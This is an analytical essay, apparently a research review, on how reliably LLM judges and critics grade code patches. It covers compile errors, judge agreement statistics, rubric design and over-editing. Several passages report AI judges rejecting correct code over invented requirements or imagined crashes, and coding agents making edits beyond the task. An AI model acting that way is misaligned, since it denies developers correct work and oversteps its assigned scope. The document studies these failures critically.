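Small changes to smaller projects fail less often. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 212 commits from eight open-source C projects. The typical bug fix changed four lines. Each model was given the whole source file and the developers' commit message, and had one attempt. On the 157 commits that had a test suite, the researchers could not compile or test 14 of the changes by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The same was true of 40 changes by Ministral 3 and 59 by Qwen3-Coder, two small models that run on a laptop, though many of Qwen3-Coder's answers were empty or incomplete.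 The paper's introduction gives lower counts of compile failures, between 2 and 32.

Many of these failures came from names that sound right but don't exist. One task in jansson, a C library for JSON data, was to write a function that returns the number of entries in an object. The developers' version reads `hashtable.size`. GPT-4o and Ministral 3 called a function `hashtable_size`, and Qwen3-Coder read a field `hashtable.entries`, but the project had neither. A grader reading any of these diffs would see a short, sensible function with nothing to suggest that the name was invented.

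Sometimes the diff does contain a clue that the code won't compile. GPT-4o was supposed to fix a function in a library of data structures. The function removes an element from a double-ended queue and returns it, but it sometimes returned the wrong one. GPT-4o's new code used `deque->head`, although the field is called `first` and the file GPT-4o had received included the declaration. The old line in the diff used `deque->first`, so a grader could have noticed the change of name.

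*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) reports that missing imports and mismatched parameter types are the two most common compile errors in model-written code, followed by undeclared variables. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini used the C++ type `uint32_t` without including the header that defines it. Detecting any of these errors depends on seeing lines that a diff often leaves out.

Newer models still make these mistakes, though less often. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026), researchers asked several models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to reword Java files while keeping them compilable. Most of the results compiled, but some had syntax errors or referred to things that didn't exist.

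How often code fails to compile also depends on the language. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that translate programs between languages, found almost no compile-stage errors in Python but many syntax errors and missing imports in Java, C and C++. In Python, an invented name shows up only as a failed test, and only if a test reaches it. Grader studies that take their labels from SWE-bench, which is all Python, therefore can't separate build failures from other failures.

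The study also found compile errors that were the evaluators' fault. Models often wrap their code in Markdown formatting or add a sentence of explanation, even when the prompt forbids it. If the evaluation program doesn't remove the extra text, the compiler rejects code that would otherwise work. When a grader accepts such code, the acceptance is wrongly counted as an error.

### What the judges in PatchEval missed

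Wei and colleagues built their benchmark, PatchEval, from publicly reported security flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. For 230 of the flaws, they prepared an isolated environment that runs an attack on the patched program and then the project's unit tests. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed patches by three models after receiving the patch, the developers' fix and a description of the flaw. Their verdicts agreed with the results of the attack and unit tests in 76% to 81% of cases.

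To show what a judge can miss, the paper reprints part of a patch for Grafana, a program that draws dashboards from databases. The flaw was in the code that builds the connection string for a MySQL database, the text that holds the username, password and address. The patch fills in a configuration object instead of joining pieces of text. It also calls `url.QueryEscape`, a function from Go's `net/url` package, on several of the values. The judge accepted the patch because the configuration object seemed a safer way to build the string. The compiler rejected it:

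```
pkg/tsdb/mysql/mysql.go:69:18: undefined: url
```

The same error appeared on the next two lines. The patch used a package that the file never imported, the reverse of the mistake in the login example. Wei and colleagues call this a syntax error, but the code parses, and the actual error is an undefined name. A diff that adds calls to `url.QueryEscape` without adding an import doesn't prove there is an error, because the file might already import the package, so the judge would have had to check the top of the file.

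The agreement figures look respectable until one compares them with a trivial judge. Only 139 of the 685 or so patches passed the tests, so a program that rejected every patch would agree with the tests in 77% to 81% of cases. The published counts are detailed enough to work out both error rates, with the three models' patches pooled:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
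| Agreement with tests | 76–81% | 77–79% | 77–81% |
| Patches accepted | 93 | 131 | 0 |
| Accepted patches that passed | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Precision | 48% | 46% | undefined |
| False acceptance rate | 9% | 13% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 68% | 57% | 100% |
| Youden index | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 |

The judges had some ability to tell good patches from bad ones, since their Youden indices are above 0, but more than half of the patches they accepted failed the tests. The Grafana patch shows that a judge can accept code that doesn't compile. The paper doesn't count how many of the accepted patches that failed the tests had also failed to build, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

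The judges' larger fault was rejecting working patches. According to Wei and colleagues, this typically happened when a patch achieved the same security aim as the developers' fix but was written differently. The judges were shown the developers' fix and apparently treated resemblance to it as evidence of correctness. This can also lead them to accept a broken patch, because a patch that closely resembles the fix may lack an import that the fix didn't need.

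The paper's results give little support to its conclusion that an LLM judge is a practical substitute for tests when an approximate answer is enough. Most of the benchmark's 1,000 flaws have no tests to run, and for those the choice of judge changes the result considerably. On the full set, GPT-4.1 accepted about 16% of the patches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 24% of the same patches.

### Amazon's critics and the 91.6% score

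Yadavally and colleagues reported a much higher figure in January 2025. Their critic, which used the early-2024 model Claude 3 Opus, predicted the results of individual hidden tests with an F1 score of 91.6%. The score is now mainly of historical interest, but how it arose is still relevant.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

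Here both refer to single tests, not whole patches. In this experiment, 85% of the tests passed. A program that always answers "pass" would have a precision of 85% and a recall of 100%:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.85 \times 1}{0.85 + 1} = 0.919$$

Predicting success for every change would give an F1 score of 91.9%, slightly better than the critic's, and an accuracy of 85%, compared with the critic's 84.8%. F1 ignores correctly predicted failures, so it hardly penalizes a critic that almost never predicts failure.

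The critic's specificity, the share of failing tests that it recognized, was 8.3%. The researchers then added a rule that counted a prediction as "fail" when the test was long and the critic's stated confidence was 65% or lower. This raised the specificity to 10.3%, so the critic still missed about nine in ten failures.

Yadavally and colleagues next combined the predictions for each patch into a "build status". A successful build here means that all the new tests pass, not that the code compiles. The critic predicted this status with an F1 score of 82.1%. The precision, recall and accuracy reported with that score imply that 69% of the patches succeeded, so always answering "success" would also give an F1 score of about 82%. The figures for several rival methods in the same comparison imply that only 31% succeeded, so the critic's apparent lead over them doesn't come from a fair comparison.

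### What wider context fixed

The Amazon researchers suspected that three lines of context around each hunk were too few, so they tried showing the critic every changed function in full. When the critic could also see a hidden test, the fuller diff made it more likely to predict a pass. It recognized 98.8% of the passing tests with that diff, compared with 79.1% when it saw only the finished functions, but it was somewhat worse at spotting failures.

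They also tested a grader with no hidden tests, only the issue and the diff, which is closer to how people use diff-reading graders. Converted from the paper's figures, its error rates were:

| Context around each change | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines | 91% | 6% | 0.02 |
| Whole functions | 90% | 9% | 0.01 |

The extra context made almost no difference, and the grader did barely better than chance. This is partly because the model was weak. But whole functions also leave out much of what a reader needs to find these errors, such as import lines, data structure definitions, and functions in other files.

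Later models do much better. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Ugare and Chandra of Meta tested how much the surrounding code helps such models. They collected 200 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, half of which passed the tests. They asked two Claude models to judge, without running the project's code, whether each patch would give the same test results as the developers' fix. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so accuracy is a fair measure.

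| What the model could use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The full text of the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| The whole project, explored freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| The whole project, with a structured template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The two groups are equal in size, so the Youden index is twice the accuracy minus one. For Opus 4.5, it rises from 0.72 with the patches alone to 0.86 with the template.

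The full text of the changed files, which would have exposed the unused import in the login example, added only 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Letting Opus 4.5 explore the project freely helped no more than that. The large gain came from the template, which made the model look things up in the code and write down, for each test, the path the program would take and whether the test would pass.

One patch for Django shows the difference. The issue was that years before 1000 did not come out as two digits, and the patch used this line:

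```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

Python's built-in `format` turns the year 476 into "0476", and the last two characters are "76", as required. Without the template, the model reasoned this way and decided that the patch worked. With the template, it searched the file and found that line 340 defines another function called `format`, which expects a date, not a number, so the patch crashes. In a compiled language with strict types, the compiler would have reported the mismatch before anyone ran a test.

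Ugare and Chandra also examined the errors that Opus 4.5 still made with the template. It sometimes assumed what a function did without following the code, or noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it. When the source code of an outside library wasn't available, it guessed what a function did from its name, and reading more of the project can't prevent such guesses.

### Training a model to predict test results

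In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models instead of prompting them. They recorded agents running commands and tests in real environments, then trained the models to predict the output. One model, which stands in for a test runner, reads the patch, the developers' fix and the tests, then writes a predicted test report followed by a verdict.

The larger version, with 72 billion parameters, matched the real test result for 77% of attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 27% of failing patches, even though it could see the answer and the tests, and wrongly rejected about 19% of passing ones, for a Youden index of 0.53. MiniMax-M2.1, a general-purpose model without this training, wrongly accepted about 44% and wrongly rejected 11%. Training made the verdicts stricter and somewhat more accurate overall.

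In the same study, an agent solved 68.4% of the problems when its commands were actually executed, and 60.2% when the study's best model predicted their output instead. An agent can recover from some false error messages, but it also misses real ones that would have helped it find a mistake.

Both 2026 studies had models predict test results for Python projects, so neither shows how well a model can predict whether C++ or Go code will compile. That could be easier, because compilers follow strict rules and don't depend on a test's inputs, but it could be harder in a large project, where one missed declaration among thousands of files can break the build.

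### Compile errors that were not there

When a patch uses a name that the diff doesn't declare, a grader that sees only the diff has to assume whether the name exists. Suppose 100 otherwise correct patches each use such a name, and in 10 of them it doesn't exist. A grader that assumes the names all exist wrongly accepts 10 patches, while one that assumes they are all missing wrongly rejects 90. Telling a grader to be more careful about compile errors can therefore do more harm than good, unless it can also look up the names.

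Graders sometimes reject correct code because they suspect errors that aren't there. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports cases in which judges rejected correct Java code for using something missing from the snippet, although it was part of Java's standard library. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a similar error, "Imagined Runtime", in which a model rejects correct code over a crash it has no concrete reason to expect.

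At Google, the false alarms about compile errors came from the rubric. Shi and colleagues ran their judge on 504 patches that had already passed the test reproducing the bug. It rejected 219 of them and cited compile errors in 5 of those rejections. None of those five patches could have had an error that stopped the build, because a patch has to compile before its test can pass.

The researchers traced the mistake to a requirement to update a C++ header file, which holds declarations that other files can share, and add the dependencies the updated header needed. The rejected patches solved the problem without using the header, so they didn't need those dependencies. The judge treated the missing dependencies as a build failure. The five cases were only about 2% of the rejections, but they were avoidable because the passing test had already shown that the code compiled.

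## Rejecting correct fixes because of unrelated edits

A grader can also reject a correct patch because it contains an unrelated edit. For example, the Django username fix might come with a spelling correction to a comment in another file. Two of the diff's three hunks are then the fix and the other is harmless, but the diff format doesn't mark which is which, so a grader has to work out what a third of the changed lines are for.

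The fix can be a much smaller part of the diff than the unrelated edits. If the programmer's text editor converts the line endings of a 200-line file, Git can list all 200 lines as removed and added again. A two-line bug fix in that file then makes up 1% of the added lines.

Human reviewers also raise more false alarms when a change includes unrelated edits. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 28 developers reviewed two changes to a small Java game. One was a new feature and the other a refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. Half the developers received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. Those who received two pull requests reported fewer false defects, but the groups didn't differ in how many real defects they found. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could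 have missed a moderate difference. Both changes were also substantial, so the result may not hold for an unrelated edit as small as a spelling correction.

### How much of a patch the fix needs

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how much of a patch is unnecessary. They collected 7,660 test-passing patches written by 18 models working in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unnecessary if the tests still passed without it.

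On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers had, but only 21% of the extra edits were in the program's code. Another 61% were in test files and 13% were in documentation. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five languages, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

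These figures overstate the waste, because a block can do something useful that no test checks. Goel and colleagues therefore also ran the code on extra inputs and counted a block as needed if it reproduced part of what the developers' patch did. The tests alone had marked 33% of all the developers' code blocks as unneeded, but with this added check the figure fell to 3%. Under the same check, the agents left more unneeded code than the developers did, but the check favours the developers because it treats their patch as the standard.

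Many reviewers would want a new test even when the issue didn't ask for one and the fix works without it, though such a test is strictly an unrelated edit. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, and the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them. The benchmark's own tests caught 77%, and the agents' tests caught 23% of the rest. Since 81.5% of the agents' patches edit a test file, a grader that penalizes every unrequested change would mark down most patches for something useful.

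The same study gives some idea of how well models can spot unneeded edits by reading. The researchers asked models to justify each hunk of their own finished patches and drop any they couldn't justify. About 66% of the dropped code hunks were unneeded, so about a third were needed. The models found only 36% of the unneeded code. They may have been lenient with their own work, but they also knew more about it than an outside grader would.

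The published counts imply that the models dropped roughly 4% of the needed code. That matters little for a patch with two blocks of code, which was about the average. But if a grader rejected a patch whenever any block looked unneeded, and misjudged each needed block independently at the same rate, it would reject about a third of correct patches with ten blocks (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

### Prompts that order a penalty

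Some designers tell the grader to lower the score for unrelated edits. The Zed editor's developers did this in *judge_prompt.hbs*, explaining that "Sometimes the LLM decides to change random code".

Suppose the only criterion for the Django fix is that both validators reject a username ending in a line break. The judge would find that two hunks meet it and that the spelling correction isn't mentioned. A 5 on the scale means the changes meet all the criteria, so the patch should get a 5. But the penalty should lower the score, and the prompt doesn't specify by how much, so the model has to decide. If only a 5 counts as a pass, the correct fix fails.

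The prompt also leaves out the original task. If the spelling correction had been part of that task but the person writing the criteria had forgotten it, the judge would penalize the patch for including a requested change.

Zed's developers had a reason to care about scope, because they were evaluating their own coding agent. Zed's instructions to the agent, reproduced in *Leaked Prompts*, are to keep changes "minimal and focused on the task" and not to fix unrelated bugs. An agent that corrects a stray comment has disobeyed those instructions. But a score from a judge that penalizes unrelated edits doesn't establish whether the patch fixes the bug.

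When the developers replaced the score with a count of the criteria met, they also dropped the instruction to be suspicious and the open-ended penalty. Brunsfeld and Scandurra explain in *Rework eval to support interpretable scores and efficient repetitions* that nobody could tell what a particular score from 0 to 5 meant. The new judge is also given the task, and every list of criteria ends with the same extra item, "There are no changes unrelated to the prompt".

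An unrelated edit now carries a definite but somewhat arbitrary penalty, which depends on how many other criteria the task has. One of Zed's example tasks has two criteria of its own, so a patch that meets both but includes an unrelated edit scores 67%. If the task had nine, the score would be 90%. Correcting one unrelated word lowers the score as much as adding 500 lines of unrequested code. The judge returns only the totals and a written analysis, so a developer has to read the analysis to find out whether the patch lost points for its fix or for unrelated edits.

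Graders can also mistake a necessary change for an unrelated one. The documentation of a small review tool on pkg.go.dev, an index of Go packages, describes files generated automatically when a database's structure changes. The tool's author removes these files from the diff because the AI reviewer might misread them as unrelated and reject the patch for "scope drift". Other rejections are based on requirements the model made up. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* lists these, along with complaints about readability, among its categories of wrongful rejection.

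A designer can also write the prompt to prevent such rejections. Li used a separate model to audit the reference labels and told it that a patch may be correct even if it differs from the developers' fix. The model was to judge whether the patch fixes the behaviour in the issue and satisfies the intent of the tests.

### When one developer's choices become requirements

Developers' own bug fixes often include unrelated changes too, such as refactoring, documentation updates or tidied whitespace, according to *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026). People don't always agree on which lines are unrelated to the fix. The paper reuses 212 changed lines that annotators had labelled in an earlier study of Java projects, and 42 of them had no consensus or no clear label.

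If a grader compares a candidate patch with a reference patch that includes unrelated edits, it might wrongly reject the candidate for making an edit that the reference lacks, or for omitting an unnecessary edit that the reference includes. If Django's developers had corrected the spelling mistake in the same commit as the bug fix, a candidate that changed only the two patterns would look incomplete.

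A rubric drafted from the reference patch can turn an incidental detail of that patch into a requirement. It can also require one way of fixing the bug when several would work, or add general advice such as keeping the change small.

### Google's study of rubrics and reviewers

Shi and colleagues studied these effects on bugs found by Google's sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as memory errors and data races while a program runs. In an initial pilot to measure how far people agree, three of the researchers each labelled 52 AI-written patches for five bugs as valid or invalid. All the patches had passed the test that reproduced the bug. Each rater judged them against a rubric they had written from the bug report and the reference patch.

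The raters' agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. They disagreed about the causes of the bugs, requirements such as code quality, and whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. Sometimes a rater had misunderstood the code.

Much of the disagreement came from the rubrics. When raters relabelled the patches using a colleague's rubric, their new labels agreed with their own earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. Two raters using the same rubric agreed at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84.

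The researchers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a rubric for each bug. Three new raters used these rubrics to label the same 52 patches and reached a kappa of 0.66. This is good evidence that a shared rubric helps, but the benefit is probably smaller than this result suggests, because the researchers wrote the rubrics after discussing those same patches and so knew which questions the rubrics had to settle.

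For the main study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 bugs, and developers edited 44 of them. The most common edit, made in 31 drafts, was to remove superfluous demands, such as "changes must be minimal" or a requirement to add tests, comments or dependencies that the fix didn't need. In 10 drafts developers loosened requirements that only the reference patch would have met, and in 9 they corrected factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

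Three raters then used the edited rubrics to label 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. They agreed on 81 patches and settled the other 34 by discussion. They labeled 44 valid and 71 invalid, although all 115 had passed the test for the bug.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same patches in four set-ups. The paper reports precision and recall, from which one can work out the number of errors:

| What the judge received | Valid patches rejected | Invalid patches accepted | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Youden index |
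|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 3 of 44 | 22 of 71 | 7% | 31% | 0.62 |
| Draft rubric | 15 of 44 | 19 of 71 | 34% | 27% | 0.39 |
| Draft without the standard template | 8 of 44 | about 35 of 71 | 18% | 49% | 0.33 |
| Reference patch, no rubric | 7 of 44 | 29 of 71 | 16% | 41% | 0.43 |

Human editing of the rubrics raised recall from 0.66 to 0.93, because the judge wrongly rejected 3 valid patches instead of 15. Precision rose from 0.60 to 0.65 because the judge accepted 12 more valid patches and only 3 more invalid ones (22 instead of 19). Shi and colleagues instead attribute the rise in precision to the removal of errors that had misled the judge into accepting invalid patches.

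The judge did better on the Youden index with the reference patch alone than with a draft rubric, and about equally well on Cohen's kappa (0.39 and 0.38). With the reference patch, it rejected half as many valid patches but accepted 10 more invalid ones. An unedited rubric may therefore be no better than showing the judge the developers' fix.

The edited rubrics had an advantage in this comparison because the human raters had used them too. If an edited rubric wrongly allowed or forbade something, the raters and the judge would probably have made the same mistake, and the comparison wouldn't show it. The study also doesn't separate the effect of deleting demands for minimal changes from the effects of the other rubric edits, so it can't show how many of the 12 rescued patches the judge had rejected for unrelated edits.

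### A judge more lenient than the reviewers

With the edited rubrics, the judge was more often too lenient about unnecessary changes than too strict. It disagreed with the human consensus on 25 patches, and Shi and colleagues attribute 9 of these disagreements to unnecessary changes. Only 3 of the 25 were wrongful rejections, so in at least 6 of the 9 the judge must have accepted a patch that the reviewers had rejected for unnecessary changes.

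One likely reason is that the developers had deleted the requirement for minimal changes from the rubrics. The judge had no written reason to reject a patch for an extra edit, while the reviewers could still apply their own standards. Those standards differed among the reviewers, who at first disagreed on 34 patches, 9 of them because of unnecessary changes.

The judge did much worse on the disputed patches in general. It wrongly accepted 14 of the 25 (56%) that the reviewers eventually called invalid, compared with 8 of the 46 invalid patches (17%) on which they had agreed from the start. Some of its errors may therefore stem from unsettled criteria for a valid patch more than from a failure to understand the code.

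In this study, a patch can also be "invalid" because it breaks a specific requirement in the rubric, such as one about coding style, design or where the change belongs. This was the reason for about 61% of the judge's rejections in its larger run on 504 patches. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some patches rejected for this reason may still fix the bug.

### Whether scope is part of correctness

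An unrelated edit might break something, which is one reason to reject a patch that contains one. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded code blocks they tested changed what the program did on some input, for example by raising an error or hiding one. These changes aren't necessarily faults, but nobody asked for them and the benchmark's tests didn't check them.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted a bug in a short Python function. A developer could fix it by changing one line, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Both fixes passed all five tests. The researchers then had a model classify 530 repairs from five leading models. All the repairs passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's outputs or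 side effects. A program that relies on the old outputs could fail after a repair that changes them, even though the tests pass.

Large patches also take more effort to review. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. In 95% of the pairs with a clear majority, the developers chose the repair with less excess editing. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches for their own projects also rejected many for poor code quality, even though those patches passed the tests.

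Shi and colleagues propose a "Rule of Minimalism", under which any patch with unnecessary changes would be invalid. They expect it to resolve the inconsistencies between raters, but people would still have to agree on which changes are unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues had one person audit 100 working repairs with especially large edits. In about 18% of the cases this person could decide, the repair was a valid alternative fix with no unnecessary changes. The rule would also impose on every patch a requirement that Google's developers had deleted from individual rubrics as superfluous.

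A case in *Adversarial Review* (2026) shows how hard this can be to decide. The task was to give Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, an option to write tables with several header rows. A 24-line patch added the option and passed the hidden tests. In another attempt, a reviewing model generated a question about what would happen if someone called the `read` function separately. The resulting 32-line patch, which also removed the setting `start_line=3` and added a `read` method, failed the tests.

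The paper presents the additions as edits that the issue didn't require. But the fix that Astropy's developers merged also removes that setting and adds a `read` method. The setting specifies the line where the data begins, and 3 is right only for a table with one header row. The longer patch seems to be a failed attempt at a sensible change. A grader that rejected it for its scope would have reached the right verdict for a bad reason, and might have rejected the developers' fix as well.

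It is also unclear whether developers prefer narrow edits. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used about 500 cases in which a developer asked for a code change and chose between two models' versions. A model compared each pair on qualities such as brevity, clarity and faithfulness to the instruction. The researchers then estimated how much weight the developers and each of 13 AI judges gave to each quality.

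The paper's introduction states that developers expect edits to be precise, which would support penalizing unrelated edits. Its discussion of the results suggests the opposite, since the judges seem to focus on whether a version made the requested change correctly and minimally, while the developers seem to treat an edit as a chance to improve the code. The main measured difference was that judges tended to give clarity too little weight. None of the 13 judges differed detectably from the developers on brevity or on faithfulness to the instruction. The study also measures which version people preferred, and they can prefer one even when both are correct or both are wrong.

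Models can also favor unrequested improvements when asked about code quality. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed two models 146 pairs of code samples, each from before and after a refactoring that people had approved. The models chose the refactored version as clearer and easier to maintain in 92% and 83% of cases. The refactored version always came second, so a bias toward the second answer could have inflated these figures. But a judge with Zed's old prompt would have had to penalize the same refactoring if it had appeared in a bug fix.

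The best argument for scoring scope separately is that it varies independently of whether the patch works. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of problems a model solved and the share of its code that was needed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the problems, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. A single verdict that mixed the two measures could therefore rank a model that solves more problems below one that leaves less unneeded code, without showing why. Goel and colleagues recommend reporting the two measures side by side, and Zhu and colleagues also treat the size of an edit as a separate measure of quality.

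Combining whether the fix works and whether the diff contains unrelated edits into one verdict also makes error rates hard to interpret. Suppose 100 patches all fix their bugs, and 20 of them contain a harmless unrelated edit. A strict grader rejects only those 20, and a lenient one accepts all 100. If the reference labels come from tests, the strict grader has a false rejection rate of 20% and the lenient one has no errors. If the labels come from maintainers who refuse any unrelated edit, the same verdicts give the strict grader no errors and the lenient one a false acceptance rate of 100%, because it accepts all 20 patches labelled wrong.

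A grader that scores scope separately should still reject a patch if an extra edit breaks the program. If the spelling correction were in an error message that another program searches for, it could cause a failure, and the patch would be wrong even if it fixed the username bug. An edit to a comment can't cause a failure, so the grader can report it as unrelated, still call the fix correct, and let the maintainer decide whether to remove the edit.

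Removing extra code can also break a correct fix. Goel and colleagues deleted every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's existing tests. This removed about two thirds of the unneeded code, but 11% of the patches then no longer solved their task.

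## How prompts, comments and coding style change the verdict

An AI grader's verdict can change even when the program's behaviour doesn't. The wording of the prompt or a comment in the code can make the grader stricter. Researchers measure these effects by having a model judge the same program with and without one harmless difference, then comparing the error rates.

Most of this research uses single functions or short contest programs, not patches. These tasks give the model nearly all the relevant code, so missing context causes fewer errors than it would in a large project. A patch also comes with unchanged lines, project conventions and often a long issue description, which could strengthen or weaken the effects. The models tested came out between 2023 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their developers have since released successors to all of them.

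### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In March 2026, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* described "systematic overcorrection", in which models reject correct code for faults it doesn't have. Five models judged whether solutions to more than 700 small Python tasks met the tasks' descriptions. Each task had a correct and a buggy solution. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short programming exercises, and QuixBugs, which contains algorithms with known bugs.

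The models used three prompts. The short prompt asked only for yes or no. The explanation prompt asked for yes or no and then a brief reason. The repair prompt asked for yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. On HumanEval, the false rejection and false acceptance rates were:

| Judge | Short prompt | Explanation prompt | Repair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
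| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |

The repair prompt made the verdicts worse overall, though the researchers describe a trade-off between the two kinds of error. On MBPP with the short prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 184 correct functions and wrongly accepted 19 buggy ones. With the repair prompt, it wrongly rejected 451 correct functions, an increase of 267, and could have caught at most 19 more buggy ones. In the main run, the repair prompt lowered the Youden index of every model on every collection. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, it fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

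The result is weaker for Gemini. When the researchers reran the repair prompt before testing a remedy, Gemini's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 34% to 25%, and its rates on all three collections were slightly lower than with the short prompt. Claude's rate on HumanEval rose from 36% to 46% between the two runs. A 10-point difference between prompts could therefore be noise, but the increases for GPT-4o and Llama were larger and appeared again in the second run.

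Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. MBPP describes many tasks in a single sentence and leaves the details to tests, which the judges didn't see. With the short prompt, all five models rejected more correct solutions on MBPP than on HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval.

### Why the repair prompt makes judges stricter

The researchers think that asking a model for reasons and fixes makes it look for faults, so it invents requirements or reports errors it can't demonstrate. Writing the explanation might lead the model to a wrong conclusion, or the request itself might suggest that the code is faulty.

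The explanation is unlikely to be the cause, because the prompts ask for the verdict first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so unless it reasons privately beforehand, an explanation it hasn't written yet can't affect the verdict. GPT-4o's contradictions fit this account. When the researchers had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict, it found 61 contradictions among its own answers. In 93% of them, it had rejected the code and then given an explanation that favoured it.

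The request for a fix is a more plausible cause. The repair prompt requires more work only after the model answers "no", so much of its text is about what to do with faulty code. In the main run, four of the five models had higher false rejection rates with the repair prompt than with the explanation prompt on all three collections, but Llama's rates fell. Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect. Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, it raised the false rejection rate in 8, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in 1.

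However, the researchers tried only one wording of each prompt, so they can't separate the effect of requesting a fix from the effect of the rest of the text. A cleaner test would use the short prompt every time and ask for the fix in a separate message after the verdict. If the request makes judges stricter, the extra rejections should disappear.

Ugare and Chandra's template, which made the model trace the code before giving a verdict, improved accuracy on real patches.

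In 48% of the 4,190 wrongful rejections that came with a reason, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as `<` instead of `≤`), and 12% rested on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. This strictness therefore differs from a penalty for unrelated edits, because the judge is wrong about what the code does. But the models wrote these reasons after their verdicts, so they may not have caused the verdicts.

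The proposed remedy for false rejections is a filter that runs the code when a judge rejects a program and offers a fix. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. If the original passes, the filter changes the verdict to accept. On HumanEval, the filter cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 71% to 23% and raised its false acceptance rate from 0% to 2%.

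The correct solutions should pass the benchmark's own tests, so the filter should recover nearly all of them. The remaining 23% suggests that some of GPT-4o's extra tests had the wrong expected result. A project that already has good tests for a change can also run them without first using a grader.

### Human-written code and harmless rewrites

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (July 2025) found that the choice of prompt mattered much less. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by human developers and the rest by the same eight models. The functions attempted problems from CoderEval, a benchmark with tests for each function. The researchers first removed 27 problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

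They tried four prompts, including one without a rationale and two that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, had a kappa of 0.15 to 0.21 with the Java test results and 0.05 to 0.11 with the Python ones. Kappa combines the two kinds of error, so these narrow ranges could still hide a shift from one kind to the other.

With the prompt that the researchers chose for their main results, GPT-4-turbo made these errors:

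| Language | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 28% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Python | 54% | 35% | 0.11 |

The judges were especially strict with human-written code. A judge's bias score is the share of functions it accepted minus the share that passed the tests, so a positive score means it accepted more functions than passed. In Java, GPT-4-turbo's score ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 depending on which model wrote the code, but was −0.47 on human code.

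That comparison exaggerates the difference. All the human-written functions passed their tests, so a judge could err only by rejecting them. A fair comparison includes only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of those written by humans and, judging by the published figures, only about a fifth of those written by models.

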